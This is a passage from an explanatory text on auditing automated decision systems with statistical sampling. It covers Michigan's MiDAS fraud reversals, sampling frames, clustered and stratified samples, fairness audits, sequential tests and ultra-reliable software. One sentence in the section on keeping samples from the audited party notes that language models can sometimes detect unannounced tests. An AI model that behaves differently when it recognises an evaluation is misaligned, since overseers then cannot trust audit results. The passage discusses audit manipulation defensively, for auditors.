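By the end of 2016, the agency had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned its findings in 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied the 93% to the state's fraud findings in general, although the article explained that the review covered only some of them. The reviewed cases were not a random sample, because the agency had started with the ones the computer decided alone (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance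 Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The cases left for 2017 had also involved agency staff and contact with the claimant (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

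| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reported 43,928 reversals in total. Applying the early 93% rate to all 62,784 cases would have predicted about 58,700, nearly 15,000 too many. The agency's totals changed between announcements, from roughly 50,000 cases in May to 62,784 in August, so the early and final figures cannot be matched case by case.

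A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. But in the cases with staff involvement, according to its May announcement, 72% of the reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Some reversals therefore reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. MiDAS would have had a much lower error rate if it had only flagged possible overpayments and left people to decide what to do about them. A consulting firm had recommended that examiners review MiDAS's proposed decisions.

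The 44% is also a poor estimate of how often careful investigators would have been wrong. Staff could make findings using the same rules as the computer, and it wasn't always clear whether a person or the computer had made a finding. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness attributed the findings to an examiner, but the case log marked the final steps as automatic, and they occurred within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

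An audit of the live system would have exposed the problem quickly if the reviewers had looked for evidence of intent. In a random sample of 300 findings made by computer alone, about 255 would have been wrong, giving a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of roughly 81% to 89%. Even 20 cases would have been enough to show a problem, since the chance of half or more being right was about 1 in 4,000. But if the reviewers had applied the agency's rules, which counted an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, they would have passed nearly every case.

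The base rate helps explain why that rule did so badly. If people who commit fraud are no more likely to ignore a questionnaire than people who make honest mistakes, silence leaves the odds of fraud unchanged. The share of fraud findings that are correct then equals the base rate of fraud among people with a discrepancy. Some people had innocent reasons for not responding. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), told the agency that its messages had gone to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended. The agency eventually decided in his favor and returned his money, and the court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state.

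An audit of all claims could have missed the problem. If MiDAS had screened a million claims (an invented figure), its roughly 34,000 wrong computer-only findings would have been 3.4% of the total. Leaving aside undetected fraud and the cases referred to investigators, the agency could have reported that the system was correct on about 97% of claims. To measure the system's sensitivity, the agency would have needed to estimate undetected fraud, which the later review could not provide because it covered only people the agency had already accused.

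## Drawing the cases to be checked

The calculations so far mostly assume random samples, but auditors often check whichever cases are easiest to get, and those may also be easier for the machine to decide correctly. Checking more of them doesn't fix this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate for that kind of case.

### The sampling frame

Medicare recovers overpayments from doctors and hospitals by checking a sample of their claims and projecting the result onto the rest. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a probability sample in its *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019). In a probability sample, every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal, because weights can correct for known differences, as they do for enriched samples. But if a manager picks files that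 look typical, nobody knows what chance each file had, so weights can't correct the result.

An auditor draws the sample from a list called the sampling frame. CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2023) lets auditors leave out some claims, such as those already reviewed, but the estimate then covers only the claims in the frame. Auditors must also keep everything needed to recreate the frame and the sample.

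Medicare's auditors extrapolate from a sample to existing claims, but an organization that wants to automate has to extrapolate to future decisions. The best sampling frame is therefore usually a complete list of recent decisions of the kind it will automate, made by the same version of the system at the same threshold. If it will automate only claims under $1,000, larger claims don't belong in the frame.

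### Convenience samples and missing cases

British police use face recognition software to search about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it on 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers' photographs were taken in 2022, and the photographers retook pictures that were out of focus or showed closed eyes. When the volunteer was in the test database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

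Real searches often start with images from security cameras, dashcams or doorbells, so the result may not hold for them. The National Physical Laboratory notes that match scores can change with image quality, and that police may have to adjust the threshold. One advantage of using volunteers was that the testers knew who was in every picture. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, recommend that auditors who cannot sample the target population at random state their conclusions in terms of the population they did sample.

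Archives of old cases have a similar problem, because they tend to contain cases with a recorded outcome and leave out open disputes and cases that nobody followed up. They also leave out newer kinds of cases. If a bank introduced instant transfers last year, an archive from before then contains none, however risky they are.

Leaving out hard cases usually makes a system look better. Suppose software misreads 3% of legible claim forms and 40% of illegible ones, and 8% of forms are illegible. The true error rate is about 6%, but an auditor who sets the illegible forms aside will report 3%. The 3% figure would be fair only if the live system also sent illegible forms to a person. The National Physical Laboratory kept unreadable photographs in its test and treated each as a search that returned nobody, which counts as a miss if the person is in the database and as a correct result otherwise.

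Missing files need similar care. If 15 of 300 files are missing and 20 of the other 285 decisions are wrong, ignoring the missing files gives an error rate of 7.0%. The rate in the full sample could be from 6.7%, if all the missing decisions were right, to 11.7%, if they were all wrong. CMS counts a claim as improper if the provider doesn't supply the records, which also removes any incentive for providers to lose damaging records.

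### Stratified samples

Stratified sampling means drawing a separate random sample from each group (stratum) of cases, as in the earlier search for missed frauds near the bank's threshold, and weighting the results by group size. This guarantees enough cases from groups that a simple random sample might barely include.

An insurer might receive 90% of its claims online, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% on paper, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate would be 3.8%. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of allocating 600 checks.

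| Online and paper claims checked | Standard error, all claims | Standard error, paper claims |
|---|---|---|
| 540 and 60 (typical simple random sample) | 0.78 | 5.2 |
| 300 and 300 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| 455 and 145 | 0.68 | 3.3 |

The division in the last row gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It assigns checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, so more variable groups get more checks than their size alone would give them. The equal split is nearly as precise for the overall rate and much more precise for paper claims. An auditor who doesn't know the error rates beforehand can estimate them from a small pilot sample.

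### Clustered samples

It is often cheaper to check many cases from a few hospitals or branches than a few cases from many. But cases from one place tend to resemble each other. If one hospital has an old scanner that confuses the software, its hundredth scan adds little to what the first 99 revealed. The design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

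Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

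Suppose an auditor checks 100 cases at each of ten hospitals and finds an error rate of 10%. If ρ is 0.05, meaning here that hospitals' error rates typically differ from the average by about seven percentage points, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 1,000 cases therefore have an effective sample size of only 168 independent cases. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5.5% to 14.5%, while an auditor who ignored the clustering would report 8% to 12%. Checking 500 cases per hospital would raise the effective sample size only to 193, and no number of cases from those ten hospitals could raise it above 200. Checking ten cases at each of 100 hospitals would give an effective sample size of 690.

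The face recognition test also has clusters, because its 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database used photographs of only 401 people. At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches returned a false match. The standard error would be 0.26 percentage points if the searches were independent, but the National Physical Laboratory reports 0.5. That implies a design effect of nearly 4 and an effective sample size of roughly 1,000.

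Test cases for language models are often clustered too, because developers generate many prompts from one template or sample many answers to one prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which measures how often language models name individuals, used 20 answers per prompt and found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

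An auditor can't reuse the ρ from one measurement for another, even with the same data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 clustered rows that were as informative as 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that calculates the standard error directly from the clustered results, without assuming a value of ρ. However, such estimates are unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

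### Error rates in small groups

The 2.7% rate of false matches is an average over groups with very different rates. The table shows what the rate would be if each group made up the same share of police searches as it does of arrests, using arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites. The table covers only searches for people who are not in the database.

| Person searched for | False match rate in the test | Share of arrests | False matches per 100,000 searches |
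|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.0% | 69% | 0 |
| White woman | 0.1% | 13% | 13 |
| Black man | 0.4% | 9% | 34 |
| Asian woman | 3.0% | 0.7% | 20 |
| Asian man | 5.3% | 7% | 383 |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 1% | 100 |

The overall rate falls to about 0.55%, because the test included far more women and members of ethnic minorities than the arrest figures do. The rate for Black women is still 9.9%, or 18 times the average. The people most at risk are those in the database whom the software wrongly returns as possible suspects, and most of them belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The actual rates would also depend on the makeup of the database and on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software found only 92% of the people who were in the database.

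The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches. It describes the differences between groups but gives no figures for them. It also says that trained staff check every match and that the government has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups.

Even a test designed to compare groups can have few people in each group. The 9.9% rate comes from 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

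Singh and colleagues show how many cases a comparison of two groups needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the usual 5% significance level, the total is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (s₁ + s₂) / gap)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. The example is a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. It predicts a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, so the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.48 and the gap is 0.093. The formula gives a sample size of 855, split almost equally between the groups. Only 6.6% of the people in the data are Black, so a simple random sample would need about 3,400 people to do as well. Detecting the 11-point gap in sensitivity requires 1,379 people even with the best split, and detecting the three-point gap in specificity requires 6,540.

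This test starts from the assumption that the groups are equal unless the data show otherwise, so a small audit will often miss a real difference. Singh and colleagues point out that an organization auditing its own model may prefer to reverse this assumption and require evidence that any gap is tolerably small. The reversed test is the right one for automation, because a lack of data then counts against approval.

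With many groups, some will look bad or good by chance. If an auditor calculates separate 95% bounds for 58 independent groups, there is a 95% chance that at least one is wrong. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) gives bounds that hold for all groups at once, using the bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws cases from the audit sample, with replacement, to make new samples of the same size. In each new sample, it recalculates every group's error rate and records the largest deviation from the original results, adjusted for group size. The deviation exceeded in only 5% of the new samples sets the margin for every group. Groups can overlap, so one person can count as a woman, as Black and as under 25.

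The drawback is that the method certifies few of the groups that meet the standard when the sample is small. In one simulation, it certified about 15% of them with a sample of 100 cases, and 71% with 1,600. An auditor who only wants a list of groups to investigate can accept a weaker guarantee. Cherian and Candès applied the method with this weaker guarantee to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of the list made up of wrongly included groups to 10%. Both methods require a random sample that the developers didn't use to train the model.

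### Searching for failures

Bounding the error rate for each group works only for groups that someone has thought to define. The alternative is to look for failures by checking a few cases, then checking more of the kinds on which the system does poorly. This can find a weakness quickly, but the sample then contains too many hard cases to estimate average accuracy, so 20 mistakes in 50 such cases would not imply an overall error rate of 40%.

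Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a search can establish. They set two hypotheses against each other:

- **The model's hypothesis:** every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases, such as 5%, meets a minimum accuracy.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** the auditor's search will find a group below that minimum within a fixed budget of checks.

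Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the system has a serious weakness. Rejecting the auditor's shows only that the system passed this particular search.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar, picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system performs worse there than it should. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 63%. Each mistake multiplies the money by 0.37 / 0.17, or about 2.2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63 / 0.83, or about 0.76. Four mistakes in a row at the start would turn the dollar into more than $20. If every group meets the minimum, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the groups and whenever they stop. After spending the budget, the auditor places similar bets in the other direction to reject their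 own hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it earlier.

A pass certifies that the whole system is robust only if the search strategy would eventually find any failing group, and only in the limit of a very large budget. Even then, it doesn't rule out failures in groups smaller than the chosen share. In simulations, systems with a planted weakness often passed audits that used weak search strategies.

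The framework's real-world test used a language model that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a required minimum of 83% agreement, an audit of the average could have passed the model. The adaptive search came to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each case's category. An organization deciding whether to automate can use a random sample to estimate the error rate and an adaptive search to look for failures that the average hides.

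### Keeping the sample out of the audited party's hands

If a vendor knows which cases an auditor will check, it can have staff quietly correct them first. It can also tune the system to those cases without improving it on any others. Influencing the sampling frame is just as useful, because the vendor could leave out a troublesome branch. A vendor that can't influence the sample might still pass the audit with one model and then switch to another.

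Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues analyze that last possibility in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* In their setup, the auditor compares how often a model gives a positive answer in two groups. The company can replace the model afterwards, but the new one must give the same answers on the audited cases, because the auditor could ask about those again. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing cases protects against this better than random sampling with suitable numbers from each group.

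Random sampling doesn't protect much against a company that replaces its model after the audit either. The difference between the groups can be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200. After an audit of 10% of each group, the replacement model's difference could still vary over a range of 180 points, because nothing constrains its answers on the other 90%. This worst case assumes a dishonest company and an extremely flexible model. A random sample still gives a good estimate for the model that the auditor tested.

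An auditor can prevent some of this by drawing the sample only after the system has made and logged its decisions. The auditor should choose the random numbers and check that the log is complete by comparing it with an independent total, such as the number of payments that left the bank. Keeping a copy of the audited model and taking unannounced samples of live decisions both make later substitutions easier to detect. Secrecy is harder to ensure with language models, which can sometimes detect an unannounced test.

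## Choosing how many cases to check

The number of randomly drawn cases an auditor needs depends mainly on the error limit and the confidence the organization wants. Confidence is usually set at 95%, which means that a system whose true error rate is at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. How many decisions the system will make has little effect on the sample size, although it determines how many people the remaining errors affect.

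### Samples without errors

The simplest plan approves a system only if the auditor finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, a random case has a 1 − p chance of being right, and n independent cases have a (1 − p)^n chance of all being right. The auditor wants a system at the error limit to have at most a small chance, δ (delta), of passing:

(1 − limit)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the zero-error rule, with the result rounded up to a whole number:

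n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − limit)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Systems with error rates above the limit are even less likely to pass, so the rule covers them too.

| Error limit | Error-free cases for 95% confidence | Shortcut (3 / limit) | Error-free cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |

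Making the limit on the error rate ten times stricter requires checking ten times as many cases, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is −2.9957, almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − limit) is close to −limit when the limit is small. Aslam, Popa and Rivest explain it intuitively in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. If the error rate is at the limit and the sample is large enough that you would expect three errors, you will see at least one about 95% of the time.

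The shortcut also works in reverse. If n cases contain no errors, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this to surgeons for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can claim only that the risk is probably below 6%.

These counts are correct only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70% of errors, the auditor needs 427 clean cases instead of 299 for a 1% limit. If cases are clustered, the effective sample size, rather than the number of cases, must reach the required count. If the organization sets a limit for each group of people, it needs the full number of cases from each group.

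### Allowing a few errors

A zero-error plan often rejects good systems. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true error rate is 0.1%. The chance that all 299 sampled decisions are correct is 0.999^299, or about 74%, so roughly one such system in four would fail the audit.

The auditor can reduce this risk by checking more cases and allowing a few errors. The chance of finding c errors or fewer in n cases comes from the binomial distribution:

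P(c errors or fewer) = sum over k from 0 to c of [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For each c, the auditor finds the smallest n that brings this chance down to 5% when p equals the limit. The table gives the results for a 1% limit.

| Errors allowed | Cases to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
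| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% |

All five plans pass a system with a 1% error rate at most 5% of the time. The larger plans are more likely to pass good systems, without being more likely to pass bad ones.

The same calculation can start from the results of a finished audit. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which an audit would have only a 5% chance of finding as few errors as it did, or fewer. For 300 cases, it is 1.0% with no errors, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation.

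### The two risks in acceptance sampling

Manufacturers faced this problem before anyone audited software. A factory that receives a shipment of parts (a lot) can't test every one, so it tests a sample to decide whether to accept or reject the whole lot. The standard tables for these sampling plans date from the 1930s. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a lot with an unacceptable share of defects, and the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality. A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true share of defects. Each row of the table above contains two points on such a curve.

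NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes two common methods for choosing a plan. In one, the auditor fixes two points on the curve and solves for n and c. For example, an organization might want a system with a 0.1% error rate to pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a 1% rate to pass at most 5% of the time. Checking 628 cases and allowing two errors meets both requirements. If the organization wants systems with a 0.5% error rate to pass at least 95% of the time, and keeps the same requirement for the 1% rate, it has to check about 3,140 cases and allow 22 errors. The sample has to be larger when the two error rates are closer together.

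In an audit of automated decisions, the consumer's risk falls largely on the people the decisions affect. The producer's risk falls first on the vendor and on the organization, which keeps paying for human review it doesn't need. It can also fall on the people affected, if the human reviewers make more mistakes than the rejected system would have.

Acceptance sampling has one protection that a one-time audit lacks, because the factory samples every lot. Suppose it uses the 299-case plan, inspects every item in the lots that fail, and replaces the defects. NIST's formula for average outgoing quality then implies that, for large lots, the long-run share of defects after inspection can't exceed about 0.12%, however bad the incoming lots are. Very bad lots almost always fail and have their defects replaced, so the worst case is a steady stream of lots with about 0.33% defects. After a one-time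 audit, nobody samples the later lots, so the organization has only the evidence from the first one.

### An approximation that certifies too early

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a small language model that diagnoses patients from their records and, in most of the tests, from simulated consultations. The paper proposes that a hospital automatically accept the half of the diagnoses with the strongest supporting evidence and send the rest to doctors. The hospital would first check past cases and go ahead only if the 95% lower confidence bound on the accuracy of the accepted diagnoses was at least 95%, which sets the error limit at 5%.

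The study calculates this bound with Wilson's formula, an approximation that many statisticians recommend for general use. When there are no errors in m cases, the formula simplifies to m / (m + 2.71), which first reaches 95% at 52 cases, while the exact rule needs 59. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 6.9% chance of getting all 52 cases right, so the real confidence is 93% rather than 95%. With 150 accepted cases, the number in two of the study's tests, Wilson's formula allows three errors and the exact rule allows only two.

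The gap between the approximation and the exact rule grows at lower confidence. Qiu and colleagues also tried a lenient version with a nominal confidence of about 84%, for which 19 error-free cases are enough. A system with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass that test 38% of the time, rather than the nominal 16%. At 97.5% confidence, the approximation is slightly stricter than the exact rule and requires 73 cases instead of 72. An auditor can avoid these discrepancies by using the exact bound, which any statistical package will calculate.

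The study also shows that a small sample can reject a good system. In a group of 181 patients with liver cancer, the automatically accepted diagnoses were right 98.9% of the time. Qiu and colleagues split the patients at random 200 times, each time using 120 of them as the audit sample. About 60 of those 120 had accepted diagnoses. The system passed in only 28% of the splits, because one error among 60 lowers the bound to 92.9%, which was too low to pass.

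### Small and large populations

So far the calculations have treated the population as unlimited. If the audit concerns a fixed list, such as last year's claims, each case the auditor checks leaves fewer unknown ones, and a smaller sample is enough. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, worked out a simple formula for election officials who compare electronic vote counts with paper ballots. To be 95% sure of finding at least one bad item if a list of N contains b of them, the sample size is:

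n = N × (1 − e^(−3/b))

Rivest derived the formula by imagining that the auditor puts each item back before drawing the next. The shortcut then calls for 3N/b draws, but some of these are repeats, so the formula gives the expected number of different items drawn.

In Rivest's example, a candidate wins a county of 400 precincts by one percentage point. If a cheat changes at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, the margin there shifts by up to 40 points, so reversing the result would take at least 2.5% of the precincts, or ten. The shortcut gives 120 draws, and Rivest's formula gives 104 precincts. Aslam and colleagues later refined the formula to (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/b)), which here rounds up to 103, the true minimum. The next table uses the refined version for an error limit of 1%.

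| Decisions on the list | Error-free cases to check | Errors at the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 299 | 100,000 |

Beyond a few thousand decisions, the required sample hardly grows as the number of decisions rises. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand. If a given share of the grains are black, a handful will probably contain a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach. A rule such as "check 1% of cases" therefore makes little sense, because it would require only ten checks for 1,000 decisions but 100,000 checks for 10 million.

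The last column does grow, however. As with the bank's missed frauds, there could still be almost 100,000 errors in 10 million decisions after a clean sample of 299 cases. An organization that cares about how many people it harms should start from the number of errors it can tolerate. If that is 1,000 in 10 million decisions, its maximum error rate is 0.01%, and it needs nearly 30,000 error-free checks. At five minutes each, they would take about 2,500 hours.

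A small population can be audited with a smaller sample only when the goal is to assess the decisions the sample was drawn from. A clinic that checks 900 of its 1,000 past decisions knows almost everything about those 1,000. For predicting its next 1,000 decisions, the audit is only as informative as a random sample of 900 from a very large population, and only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

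### Stopping early

Auditors usually check cases one after another, so they may be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. Stopping then invalidates the ordinary bounds, which assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the results.

For example, an auditor checking a system against a 5% error limit plans to sample 59 cases and approve the system if there are no errors. The system's true error rate is 5%. If one error turns up, the auditor extends the sample to 93 cases, the correct size for a plan that allows one error, and then if necessary to 124, 153 and 181, allowing one more error each time. Each plan by itself would pass the system no more than 5% of the time. But the first has a 4.8% chance of passing it, and the extensions add 2.6, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1 percentage points. The total is almost 12%, and the system would eventually pass if the auditor kept extending the sample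 indefinitely.

A vendor who keeps resubmitting a failed system gets the same advantage. With a 1% limit and a new sample of 299 cases each time, a system at the limit has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five audits.

If the number of attempts is known in advance, the auditor can divide the permitted chance of error among them. Qiu and colleagues let a system that fails try again in a slower version, which makes each diagnosis five times and takes the consensus. Because there are two attempts, they calculate that each should have a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing instead of 5%. This raises the number of error-free cases required from 52 to 73 in the stricter version of their rule.

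Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the auditor look at the result after every case. The auditor picks an unacceptable error rate, such as 1%, and a good one, such as 0.1%, and tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far at the good rate to their probability at the unacceptable rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, because correct decisions are slightly more likely at the good rate. Each error multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1. The auditor approves the system if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/20.

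As with the bets in adaptive auditing, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the true error rate is 1% or more. On average, the ratio doesn't grow when the system is bad, so at most one bad system in 20 can multiply its starting value by 20. The guarantee costs some extra checks:

| Errors found | Cases needed if the plan is fixed in advance | Cases needed with Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
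| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

Wald's test lets the auditor move down the table as errors appear, whereas a fixed plan requires choosing one row before starting. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 cases on average, and it can reject a bad system quickly, for instance after two errors in the first 179 cases. If 0.1% is a poor guess, the audit may take longer, but the 5% limit on wrongly approving a bad system still holds.

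To get an anytime-valid upper bound, the auditor runs the same test against every possible error rate at once, instead of just one unacceptable rate. The bound is the highest rate that the tests have not yet ruled out, and it remains valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. After 300 cases without an error, the anytime-valid bound is 1.1% and the ordinary bound is 1.0%. With one error in 300 cases, they are 2.1% and 1.6%.

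Sequential tests are least useful when a system is close to the limit. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) applied a Wald-type test to the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. When the gap was near the permitted maximum, the audit often used up its budget without reaching a verdict. Their test also has to estimate the rates from the data, because "acceptable" and "unacceptable" each cover a range of values. They don't claim that Wald's thresholds give exact guarantees in that case. The auditor also has to check the cases in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the audit may stop before reaching the hard ones.

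### Very rare, severe errors

The zero-error rule becomes impractical when errors are rare but can kill people. In 2013, US motor vehicle crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

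Even this is optimistic, because a single death would fail the test. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. If the testers instead wanted to estimate such a death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that they would need about 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would need only about 4 million injury-free miles.

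Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the required distance in six weeks. She concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test, and warns that this deployment may never happen if regulators demand too much proof beforehand. But relying on deployment as the test would expose other road users to the risk while the evidence was still coming in.

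Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and you know nothing else about it, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To be even 50% confident that it will run safely for a billion hours, you would need to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

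Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the remaining ones take increasingly long to find. In one program, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair doesn't fully apply to the repaired program.

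An auditor may already know how earlier versions of a system performed, how its developers work and how similar systems have done elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the auditor believes before the test. Suppose earlier audits have made the auditor about 87% sure that the error rate is below 1%, and this belief carries as much weight as 200 error-free cases. The auditor then needs only 99 more error-free cases to be 95% sure. An auditor who began by considering every error rate equally likely would need 298.

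*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that auditors should use all the evidence they have when no errors have occurred, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". After 299 error-free cases, for example, the upper bound for 10 million decisions is about 100,000 errors, but someone who started with no information should expect about 33,000. The upper bound is useful for deciding whether to approve a system, but it is a poor forecast, so an organization that hired enough staff to correct 100,000 errors would probably hire too many.

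Littlewood and Strigini use the Bayesian approach but doubt that prior evidence can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. If you need an expected million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand, you must in effect believe in the million hours before you start. A good record provides limited support for that belief. If all ten of a company's earlier products met the requirement, and you knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%. Prior evidence can save a good deal of checking when the limit is an ordinary one such as 1%, but when failures must be extremely rare, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, so the argument depends on the quality of the evidence for that prior.

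*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits the debate and concludes that the original argument's basic message still holds. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more operation than before, but this increased the importance of doubts about whether the simulation was faithful and whether it recognized every failure. The paper also rejects the idea that the original argument set one numerical limit for all software. What anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

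The 1993 article also describes how to avoid needing such proof by designing the surroundings so that no single program has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power stations didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called upon, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the zero-error rule, showing a rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 successful trials, which is a lot of testing but possible.

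## How medical devices are validated before approval

In the United States, a company that wants to sell diagnostic software usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company tests the software on a sample of patients, and if the FDA accepts the results, doctors can use it on other patients. In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Its trial was unusually careful, and most AI devices reach the market with much less public evidence.

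### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if not treated in time. Fewer than half of US patients get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides within seconds whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

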